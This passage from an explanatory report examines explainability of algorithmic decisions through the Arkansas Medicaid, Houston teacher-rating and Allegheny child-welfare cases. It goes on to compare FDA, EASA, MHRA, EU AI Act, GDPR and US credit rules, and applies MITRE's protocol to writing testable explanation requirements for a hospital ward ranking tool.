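A separate lawsuit stopped the algorithm, on grounds that had little to do with explaining individual decisions. Seven recipients sued in January 2017 over how the state had adopted it. They alleged that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to a summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* on the legal website Justia. In November 2017, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. In May 2018, a lower court ruled that the department had not given the public proper notice of the new rule, as the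 department acknowledges in *Court Ordered Information*. The lower court permanently banned the method, according to Justia's summary of a 2019 decision in the same dispute.

De Liban says that of 196 people who had appealed individually at one stage, only nine won, and most of those were Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. Even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else, as Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out.

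Arkansas's next system was technically simpler but also did a lot of harm. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the recipients' lawyers write that the system found 30% of people on the programme completely ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) reports that a lawsuit over these cuts was settled for $460,000. This time the lawyers objected mainly to the missing chance to appeal, which a clearer algorithm would not have provided.

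A similar dispute has begun in Nebraska. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes Nicholas Bessey's lawsuit over the state's new home care assessments. The assessments use tools from interRAI, the research group behind Arkansas's assessment. The National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case and lists it under May 2026, alleges that the algorithm cuts care for many people. Bessey wants the court to make the state use an objective assessment that respects due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. That could include an explanation, but the Arkansas notices show why an explanation alone might not satisfy him.

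### Houston's teacher ratings

In Arkansas, recipients' lawyers could eventually get the calculation checked in court. Teachers in Houston had more trouble getting their scores checked because the company that rated them kept its method secret.

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress. Roughly, it compared pupils' test results with the results predicted from their earlier tests. The district used the ratings to appraise teachers and to help decide whose contracts to end.

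District managers saw the ratings but could not see exactly how SAS had calculated them. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district did not check the ratings itself or pay anyone else to do so. Teachers received their own ratings and general information about the method, but not enough to recalculate the ratings.

The teachers' union sued, and a federal court ruled on the district's attempt to have the case dismissed in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings, even though the lawsuit had given him much more access to the code than a teacher would normally have. Nobody had proved that any particular teacher's rating was wrong.

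The district accepted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' ratings. Because each teacher's rating depended partly on data about her colleagues, it was also difficult to explain on its own.

The judge allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. He rejected their argument that the ratings were too unreliable to use, reasoning that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So the teachers had not won a right to accurate ratings, but they might have a right to check whether the district had calculated them correctly.

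The judge relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. They knew why they had been dismissed but could not challenge the result. Houston's teachers were in a similar position. "Your pupils made less progress than expected" might be a perfectly faithful explanation of a teacher's score, but it would not reveal that someone had assigned the wrong pupils to that teacher or made a mistake in the code.

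In MITRE's terms, the teachers' case is stronger evidence for traceability than for explainability. District managers could not explain the ratings either, so the case partly fits the sample entry. But there is no known error that the managers would have caught if they had seen the reasons.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use such ratings to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could independently verify them, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. SAS did not have to reveal its code. The judge had already suggested that a company could keep its secrets, but that a public body might then have to stop using the results for decisions about people's jobs.

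### When call workers overrode wrong scores

Officials can sometimes recognise a wrong score without seeing any reasons for it. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20.

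The worker also has the caller's allegations and can look up the family's history. She then recommends whether the county should investigate. If the score is very high, the county investigates unless she gets a supervisor's approval not to.

For a time, a software fault fed the tool some incorrect input values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with a recalculation of what those scores should have been. The tool influenced workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

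This is evidence against the view that users can't judge a recommendation without its reasons. But in the study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the correctly calculated score, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad guide to what will happen to a particular child. The workers also didn't find the fault, and the tool went on producing bad scores while they made better decisions about individual calls.

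They had the advantage of other information and were allowed to use it. Arkansas's nurses also knew a lot about the people they assessed, but the state no longer let them make the decision. Dutch officials could approve a claim the model had flagged, and in 30% to 40% of cases they left the benefit unchanged or increased it. But the office's rules required them to cut benefits severely for small errors.

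Later research suggests that Allegheny's workers also tried to work out the tool's reasons. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The county had told the workers little about how the tool worked, so they developed theories from experience. Some made a game of guessing the score before they looked at it. They came to believe, for example, that the tool gave higher scores to families with many members or a long history with the county. A worker who believed this might discount a large family's high score if the new allegation was minor.

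*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such adjustments could be useful. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The smaller gap shows that they changed the pattern of decisions considerably, but it does not prove that they chose the right families to investigate.

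Guessing the reasons is still risky. If a worker wrongly believes that a score is high because the family is large, she may dismiss a warning based on something serious in a parent's record. She could get better at judging the tool by comparing her guesses with its actual reasons, but she can't do that if she sees only the score.

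## What do regulators require users to be told?

Allegheny County's call workers had to guess the reasons for a score because nobody had told them much about the tool. Regulators in several fields have written or proposed rules that would give people more information. These rules differ in who gets the explanation, what it must contain and who checks it, and some of the best known are not yet in force.

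The table compares these requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates them in the UK. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law.

| Rule or proposal | Who gets the information | What evidence satisfies it | Status in December 2026 |
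|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | Doctors and other health professionals | Software and labelling that let them review the basis for a recommendation | Law in force, with non-binding FDA guidance |
| EASA's explainability objectives | Engineers, investigators and crews | Documents and tests from the company seeking approval | Proposals |
| MHRA's AI Airlock workshop | Developers, regulators, clinicians and patients | None, because it was a discussion | No legal force |
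| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations using high-risk systems, and the staff who oversee them | Instructions, design documents and an assessment, usually by the provider itself | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people | An explanation from the organisation that made the decision | Original date of August 2026, but uncertain effect before the other duties apply |
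| GDPR, Article 15 | Affected people | An intelligible account of how the system used their data | In force |
| US credit-denial notices | Refused applicants | The main reasons the lender actually used | In force |
| UK data regulator's types of explanation | Mainly affected people | Records and explanations that follow the guidance | Non-binding guidance |

### The American test for medical advice software

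US law on medical advice software comes closest to MITRE's sample entry. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, so its developer may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. In December 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

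1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. Its developer intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

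The fourth condition makes explanation optional. A developer who can't or won't show the basis for the advice can still seek to sell the software as a device. Congress in effect let the doctor's ability to check the advice replace the FDA's own checks, which is sensible if doctors do check. The arrangement also allows for opaque systems, whose developers can offer evidence of performance instead of reasons.

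However, the condition depends on what the developer intends. A developer might sincerely intend doctors to review the basis for every recommendation, and most doctors might still click "accept" without looking.

In its guidance, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The description should be in plain language and cover the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant information and flag anything missing or unexpected in the record.

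Most of this would make a system "comprehensible" in MITRE's terms. The FDA comes closer to "explainable" when it adds that it will help doctors to see how the software applied its logic to their particular patient.

### An example on each side of the line

Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical programs, one that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient and one that ranks treatments for a patient with depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, and neither is for urgent decisions.

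The chemotherapy program is not a device. Its developer gives doctors the full study reports, a short summary of how strong each study is, and an explanation of how the studies were chosen. Doctors can see the basis for the ranking, which studies best match their patient, and the warnings on each drug's label.

The depression program is a device. It shows the doctor which facts from the record it used, but not the full reports, the best-matching studies or the drug warnings.

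The FDA distinguishes between the programs by whether the doctor has the material to check the advice herself, not by their accuracy or the harm they could do. If anything, a bad choice of chemotherapy seems the more dangerous mistake.

Another example, closer to modern machine learning, is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails the fourth condition partly because doctors can't find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". They also don't know exactly which information the program took from the record, or whether the developer tested it on data independent of the training data, and good average results would not make up for any of these gaps.

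### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's September 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption strictly. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, it disqualified various kinds of software that the FDA's 2019 draft would have exempted, and it excluded support for time-critical decisions. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that, under the third condition, the FDA treated urgency as a sign that software was directing the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it.

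The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. Even so, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift towards deregulation, and the four conditions in the law stayed the same.

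The FDA's guidance now considers urgency only under the fourth condition. That is the right place for it, because a doctor who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation is in much the same position as the Patriot crew, even if she is shown the basis. The guidance cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper on time-critical decisions.

Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore still a device, however well it explains the alarm. Sepsis Watch would presumably be a device too. However, FDA officials explained at a public briefing, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that even software for intensive care can qualify as non-device software if doctors have time to consider its reasons.

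The other important change concerns software that issues a specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

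That is a fair description of a modern MYCIN, although advice on meningitis would probably be too urgent to qualify. The fourth condition matters more when the software gives a single answer, because the doctor has only the reasons to judge it by, without a list to remind her that there are alternatives.

### Who checks that doctors can review the basis?

The developer usually decides whether its software is exempt. A company that believes its software qualifies can ask the FDA for an opinion, but the exemption would mean little if every company had to apply for it. According to the guidance, some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. When someone at the briefing asked what kind of test would be enough, the FDA had no specific recommendation and said only that it might ask for test results if it doubted that a product qualified.

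The officials also said that software using a large language model can qualify if it lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations. But suppose a model recommends a drug and cites a guideline that supports it. The doctor can read the guideline and see that the recommendation is justifiable without knowing whether the guideline influenced the model's choice. "The basis for such recommendations" seems to mean whatever actually led the model to recommend the drug, but the guidance doesn't explain how anyone would establish that.

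An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 on generative AI, which includes language models, does not settle the question either. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not say which generative tools count as devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes one idea from the paper, a "competency-based approach" loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, which would put more weight on what a system can do than on whether it can show its reasons. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

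### Explanations for engineers and for crews

The FDA's fourth condition concerns only readers who are health professionals. EASA distinguishes the people who build and investigate a system from those who use it in flight.

Issue 2 of the EASA concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. It puts "development and post-operations" explainability under AI assurance and "operational" explainability under human factors.

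Engineers need explanations because they can't check a trained model by reading its code. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that ordinary software does what its instructions specify, but a machine-learning component's behavior depends largely on data. Their working group, which included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Renault, listed explainability among seven main challenges in certifying such systems.

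Under EASA's objectives for development, the company seeking approval should identify everyone other than the end user who needs explanations, such as its engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. It should work out what each group needs and choose methods of explanation to match. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its behaviour.

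Under the objectives for crews, the company decides, based on the task, what explanation the user needs for each output, if any. The explanation has to be clear and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. Its detail should suit the user's expertise and the situation, its timing should suit the urgency, and the user should be able to ask for more. The company also has to make sure the explanation is valid.

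If a system finds the runway with a camera, an engineer might study which parts of the image it responds to and discover that it depends on painted markings that some airports don't have. A pilot on final approach can't use that analysis. She needs to know that fog has lowered the system's confidence, early enough to abandon the landing.

This division fits the accidents described earlier better than a general demand for explanations would. Engineers and trainers needed to find the problem with the Patriot's broad criteria before the war, while the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen needed a single fact during the emergency.

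EASA says that the concept paper isn't definitive guidance, but that the agency may refer to the material in individual certification projects. A company could therefore encounter these objectives before they become rules.

In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each part of aviation.

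EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper. The new issue adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is supervising a flight, explanations given during it can't help anyone, which leaves only what engineers learned beforehand and what investigators can recover later.

### The AI Airlock workshop

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a programme in which regulators and companies use real products to work through regulatory problems. On 18 March 2025 it held an online workshop on what explanations different people need. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* lists participants from the MHRA, the National Health Service, industry, universities and NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments. It lists no patients, although the discussion covered what patients want.

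The participants used OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments, as their example. One model extracts facts from the patient's record, and a second matches those facts to treatments using sources such as NICE guidelines and clinical trials. A mistake in either step could produce bad advice. If the first model extracted the wrong tumour stage, the second could apply the guidelines correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

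They discussed three ways to explain OncoFlow:

- An explainability statement is a written description of how the system works. Participants thought that existing statements often said too little about how users would interpret them, and suggested a standard template that the MHRA could endorse.
- "Model reasoning" sets out the steps from the patient's data to the recommendation, rather like a flowchart. Participants expected it to take time to read at first. They agreed that it must show which information is missing, since a health record may leave out a patient's preferences or home life.
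- Quantitative methods estimate how much each input mattered. One chart showed which words in a clinical report most affected the facts the system extracted. Participants worried that such factors might not match clinical reasoning, and that the methods themselves would need explaining.

Showing the clinician the extracted facts would be the most useful of these for catching the misread tumour, because she could compare them with what she knows about the patient. A general statement about OncoFlow would not reveal the mistake.

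The participants concluded that explanations should suit their audience, with a short summary first and more detail for those who want it. They recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for each group of users. They also warned that too much detail might overwhelm clinicians and too little might encourage blind trust.

The participants disagreed on some points. One thought the need for explanation depended more on the system's purpose than on whether a human was involved. Academics reported that some users are happy to adopt a system because it performs well, while others insist on reasons.

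The workshop is useful evidence of what informed people think, but nobody measured whether any of the three explanations helped clinicians or matched what OncoFlow did. Some of its claims are also overstated. For example, the MHRA calls it a "myth" that making a model interpretable must reduce its accuracy. Often it doesn't, but in one of the early pneumonia datasets the neural networks were clearly more accurate than the interpretable model.

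The document is meant to inform the National AI Commission, which is working on rules for AI in British healthcare. The MHRA says the document is not formal policy.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act covers far more than medicine or aviation. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The "provider" develops the system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

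Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

The words "where applicable" weaken this requirement considerably. Article 13 clearly entitles a bank to learn how accurate its credit model is and when it tends to fail, but it's not clear that the loan officer is entitled to the reasons for each recommendation. Whether the bank could "interpret" a bare score without those reasons is open to argument.

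Article 14 is more about the officer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse the output. Under another article, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

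The Dutch benefits model would probably count as high-risk, and it is hard to see how officials could interpret its output correctly without knowing why it had selected a claim. The authority requirement would matter just as much to people like Arkansas's nurses.

For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance. It must keep technical documents that authorities can inspect, but no outside body has to test the explanations before the system goes on sale.

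Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover most medical devices, because they are high-risk under a different part of the Act.

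The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 is in another part of the Act and appears to have kept its original date. But it may have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems.

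### Rights of the people affected

Affected people in the EU already have a stronger right under the GDPR when a decision is fully automated. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know why. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

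The court also dealt with trade secrets, which had stopped Houston's teachers from checking their ratings. A company that wants to keep its method secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the company can therefore compare the explanation with the calculation.

This right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An earlier ruling, in 2023, treated a credit score as such a decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A bank could still fall outside the rule if a loan officer actually weighs each case herself.

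American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give refused applicants the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The same commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a main reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

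The commentary also suggests a way to find the reasons in a scorecard. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed:

shortfall = average points of applicants who just passed − this applicant's points

The largest shortfalls are the main reasons. With invented figures, the result for the bank's refused applicant might look like this:

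| Factor | Average of those who just passed | This applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 19 | 1 |

The bank would have to name the postcode as the reason. The notice goes to the applicant, but the bank can't write it without finding out the reason, so the rule could also help the loan officer. Finding the reason is easy because a scorecard has separate points for each factor. A lender using a large neural network would have to rely on feature attribution instead.

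The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a broader view. Its 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute describes six types of explanation:

- rationale, meaning the reasons for the decision
- responsibility, meaning who was involved and whom to contact for a review
- data, meaning what information went into the decision and the system
- fairness, meaning how the organisation tried to prevent bias
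- safety and performance, meaning how accurate and reliable the system is
- impact, meaning how the decision may affect people

A refused applicant may care more about whom to contact than about how the model works, so it is useful that the list covers more than reasons. But he would learn about the postcode only from the first type. The guidance is not binding, and it predates the 2025 Act that rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions.

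### Do the rules reward explanations that only look adequate?

An organisation that must explain its decisions has an incentive to satisfy the regulator as cheaply as possible. A fluent, respectable explanation may do that even if it is false. The bank's screen is a good test case because it gave the applicant's debts as the reason when the model had lowered his score because of his postcode.

The American credit rules would clearly forbid the bank from citing debt in a notice, because debt was not a main reason for the score. The EU court's standard should also forbid this, since the court asked for the principles *actually* applied.

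Article 86 of the AI Act is less reliable. Suppose the loan officer saw the recommendation, looked at the applicant's debts and honestly decided to refuse him because of them. The bank could say that debt was the main element of her decision and that software had assessed the application and recommended refusal. Both statements might be accurate, but the applicant would still know nothing about the postcode's role.

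The FDA's condition for medical software has a similar weakness. A company could supply studies, inputs and a rationale that all support the recommendation, even if the model had relied on something else. The FDA can ask for usability tests, but these would mainly show whether doctors understood the material and could use it, not whether it accurately explained how the model reached its recommendation.

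The MHRA document warns that explanation methods often don't reveal how a model works and may only add another layer to interpret. It therefore says that explainability "should not be treated as a compliance exercise" or added late, and that developers should test explanations carefully with users.

This is good advice, but it wouldn't necessarily expose the bank. Participants also suggested checking whether clinicians find the explanations plausible. An equivalent check at the bank would have favoured the false explanation, because loan officers would find high debt much more plausible than a postcode. Their suggestion to compare several explanation methods is better, because a disagreement could prompt someone to investigate. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since the methods might share the same fault.

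EASA relies more on outside scrutiny. A company has to support its explanations with evidence before EASA approves the system. In a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation agency, EASA stressed that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. How well the evidence requirement works will depend on what evidence EASA accepts.

The EU court gave the best answer, because an authority or judge can check the explanation. In the Austrian case, the information Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed suggested that the customer's credit was very good, which was difficult to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract. That contradiction was obvious enough for her to see. But the bank's applicant, who did have high debts, would have no reason to suspect anything unless someone reran his application with a different postcode.

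## How is the need turned into a requirement that can be tested?

A bank can meet several of the rules on explanations by giving reasons that sound acceptable but are false. An organisation that wants to do better has to write down what its users need and how a tester could tell if that need wasn't met. MITRE's interview protocol helps with the first task but leaves most of the second to later work.

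Suppose a hospital is developing a tool that recommends which ward patients a nurse should see first. The tool uses vital signs, blood tests and age to estimate each patient's risk of getting seriously worse in the next 12 hours, then ranks all 24 patients on the ward. A nurse opens the list at the start of each shift, three times a day. The project leader has told the developers that "nurses must understand why".

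### MITRE's four phases

Ward and colleagues divide the protocol into four phases: understand, identify, discover and prioritize. The interviews take about six hours over two days.

In the "understand" phase, the project leader describes the problem, the steps the tool follows, the type of algorithm, where people are involved and the intended outcome. The interviewers would learn from this whether nurses are allowed to change the order of the list. If they aren't, they will be in the same position as Arkansas's nurses, and seeing the tool's reasons will be of little use to them.

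In the "identify" phase, the leader lists her concerns and says why she has them. The interviewers classify each concern by one of seven justifications. A concern can be a "lesson learned" from an incident, "observed" if she has watched nurses ignore an earlier list they couldn't make sense of, or "inferred" if she is going on general experience. It can also come from policy, a higher authority, tradition or other people's research.

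These labels are worth keeping because some needs are much easier to test than others. If the leader saw nurses ignore a list, the testers can recreate that situation, but if a director told her to make the tool explainable, she may not know what problem it was supposed to solve. The label has no effect on the later risk calculation, though, so a need based on a hunch can get the same rating as one based on an accident.

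In the "discover" phase, the interviewers match her words to MITRE's map. "Understand why" might mean that nurses need the reasons for a particular order ("explainable") or need to know what the tool takes into account and when it tends to go wrong ("comprehensible"). She may want both. The interviewers then show her up to three similar projects and go through the map's 11 categories for anything she has missed. When MITRE published the protocol, it had only planned the collection of past projects, so interviewers had to find similar cases from their own experience.

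In the last phase, she cuts the list to about six needs and describes the worst credible impact of leaving each one unmet. The report on the interviews states this in IF-THEN form. For the ward tool, it might be:

IF the link to the bedside monitors fails and the tool keeps ranking patients by old readings, AND the nurse can't see this, THEN she gets to the sickest patients last, AND several of them come to serious harm.

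This is much more useful than "nurses must understand why", because it specifies what the nurse has to know. She could avoid the harm without understanding anything about the model, as long as she could see that the readings were seven hours old.

### How the ratings make a need a priority

The leader next rates how severe the impact would be and how often it would happen. The interviewers look up the level of risk for those two ratings in a NIST table and ask her what level she would accept.

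In MITRE's template, the sample rating for "explainable" combines low likelihood with very high severity, which makes the risk moderate. The acceptable risk is low, so the risk exceeds the tolerance and the need belongs near the top of the list. Ward and colleagues suggest starting with the needs whose risk exceeds the tolerance by the most, though the stakeholder can reorder them.

The stakeholder chooses one of two scales for likelihood. The table shows both, with the risk that results when severity is very high.

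| Likelihood | Times per year | Times per use | Risk if severity is very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 uses | Low |
| Low | Once in 10 years to once a year | Once in 1,000 to once in 100 uses | Moderate |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 | Once in 100 to once in 10 uses | High |
| High | 10 to 100 | Once in 10 uses to once per use | Very high |
| Very high | More than 100 | Once per use | Very high |

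Suppose the leader expects the failure once in five years. On the yearly scale that is "low", so the risk is moderate and explainability is a priority. But nurses will open the list about 5,500 times in that period, so on the other scale the same failure is "very low" and the risk is acceptable. Ward and colleagues warn that risks rated on different scales aren't comparable, and that the acceptable level of risk may also depend on the scale. The leader should therefore choose the scale before deciding how much risk to tolerate.

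The risk rating is just as sensitive to severity. "Very high" severity means several severe or catastrophic impacts. If the leader expected only one patient to come to serious harm, she might choose "high", and the risk would again fall to low.

All these ratings are stakeholders' judgements. The interviewers ask for the reasons behind them but don't require incident records, and a project leader may be too optimistic about her own project. The interviewers ask her to consider whether users might have different concerns once the tool is in service, but it would be better to ask some nurses as well. The ratings are a reasonable way to decide what to work on first, but they are not evidence that missing explanations would cause harm at the rate she guessed.

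### Writing the requirements

The protocol ends with recommendations, and "make the ranking explainable" would be a typical one. A tester can't fail a tool on that, so the table breaks it into requirements that a tool could fail. All the figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to justify its own.

| What to state | Requirement for the ward tool |
|---|---|
| User | A registered nurse on an adult ward, including agency staff, after 20 minutes' training |
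| Output | The order of any two patients on the list |
| Question answered | "Why is this patient above that one?" |
| Form | Up to three reasons in plain words, each with the reading and its time, and a warning if a reading is more than four hours old |
| Timing | On the screen within two seconds of a tap, and readable in 15 seconds |
| Faithfulness | When testers swap the named readings between the two patients, the order reverses in at least 95% of 500 test pairs |
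| Effect on decisions | In simulated shifts, nurses reverse at least 60% of wrong orders and at most 5% of right ones |
| Worst credible impact | When testers cut the link to the monitors, at least nine nurses in ten stop relying on the list |

The question the explanation must answer is probably the easiest part to get wrong. The nurse is choosing between patients, so she needs to know why one comes before another. Many explanation tools would instead show why one patient's score is high, such as a temperature of 39°C. If two patients have the same temperature, that reason will appear beside both names and won't explain their order.

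The faithfulness requirement is meant to stop the tool from doing what the bank's screen did. The requirement on decisions covers the opposite problem, where the reasons are true but nurses can't use them.

The hospital can't set the limits for decisions without knowing how accurate the tool is. The earlier formula for the gain from overruling a system applies here, because two patients can only go in two orders. If the tool orders 90% of pairs correctly, nurses who just meet both limits change the share of correct orders by

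0.60 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.90 = +0.015

This is a gain of 1.5 percentage points. But if the developers improve the tool to 95%, the result is

0.60 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0175

The nurses still pass the test, but they now do worse than if they had followed the list. To match the list while catching 60% of the wrong orders, they could reverse at most 6.7% of the right ones if the tool is 90% accurate, and at most 3.2% if it is 95% accurate. The hospital should recalculate this limit whenever the tool's accuracy changes. It should also test pairs in which one patient is clearly sicker, because the order hardly matters when two patients are about equally ill.

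The threshold must also allow for chance. If 480 of the 500 test pairs pass, the result is 96%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 94% to 98%. To be confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the hospital should require about 97% in the test or use more pairs.

### What published standards make checkable

The hospital could try to copy its requirements from one of four published documents. IEEE 7001 is a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems. ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a 2025 technical specification from the international standards bodies on explainability. ETSI TS 104 224, published by the European telecoms standards body in 2025, covers "explicability". The US defence department released its Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. The table compares what each document would let someone check about the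 ward tool.

| Document | What a checker could establish | What the hospital would still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Which level of transparency, from 0 to 5, the tool reaches for each group, such as users or accident investigators | Whether the explanations are true and help nurses |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Whether the hospital worked out what each group wants from an explanation, and chose a suitable method | Any pass mark |
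| ETSI TS 104 224 | Whether documents cover the tool's purpose and data, and whether it keeps evidence of its decisions as it runs | Whether a nurse can use that evidence during a shift |
| US defence department's toolkit | Whether the team went through the questions, recorded its concerns and followed them up | The requirements themselves |

IEEE 7001 comes closest to a test. For users, its lower levels involve documentation and training material. At level 3, a user can ask for an immediate explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 she can also ask what it would do in another situation. A hospital could put "level 3 for nurses" in a contract, and anyone could check whether the function existed. But a tool that gave false reasons on request would also pass that check.

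The other three mainly help the hospital find what it has forgotten. It could follow all of them and still have to decide for itself how often an explanation may be wrong.

### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

Once the hospital has test results, it has to show what they prove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "nurses can find out why the tool put one patient above another". Evidence establishes a fact, as a test result does. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and is the part people most often leave out.

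Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli published a reusable argument for this purpose in 2020, in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. (This is not the Ward of the MITRE protocol.) To support the claim that a model is interpretable enough, a developer has to show that its explanations use the right method, in the right format and in the right context (time, setting and audience).

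The ward tool's evidence fits into this pattern as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | A gap that a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| The method is right | Results from the 500 test pairs | The pairs included no patients with missing blood tests |
| The format is right | Nurses can say in their own words why one patient comes first | They had as long as they liked |
| The time is right | The delay before reasons appear, measured on the ward's own computers | Nobody measured it at the start of a shift, when every nurse logs on |
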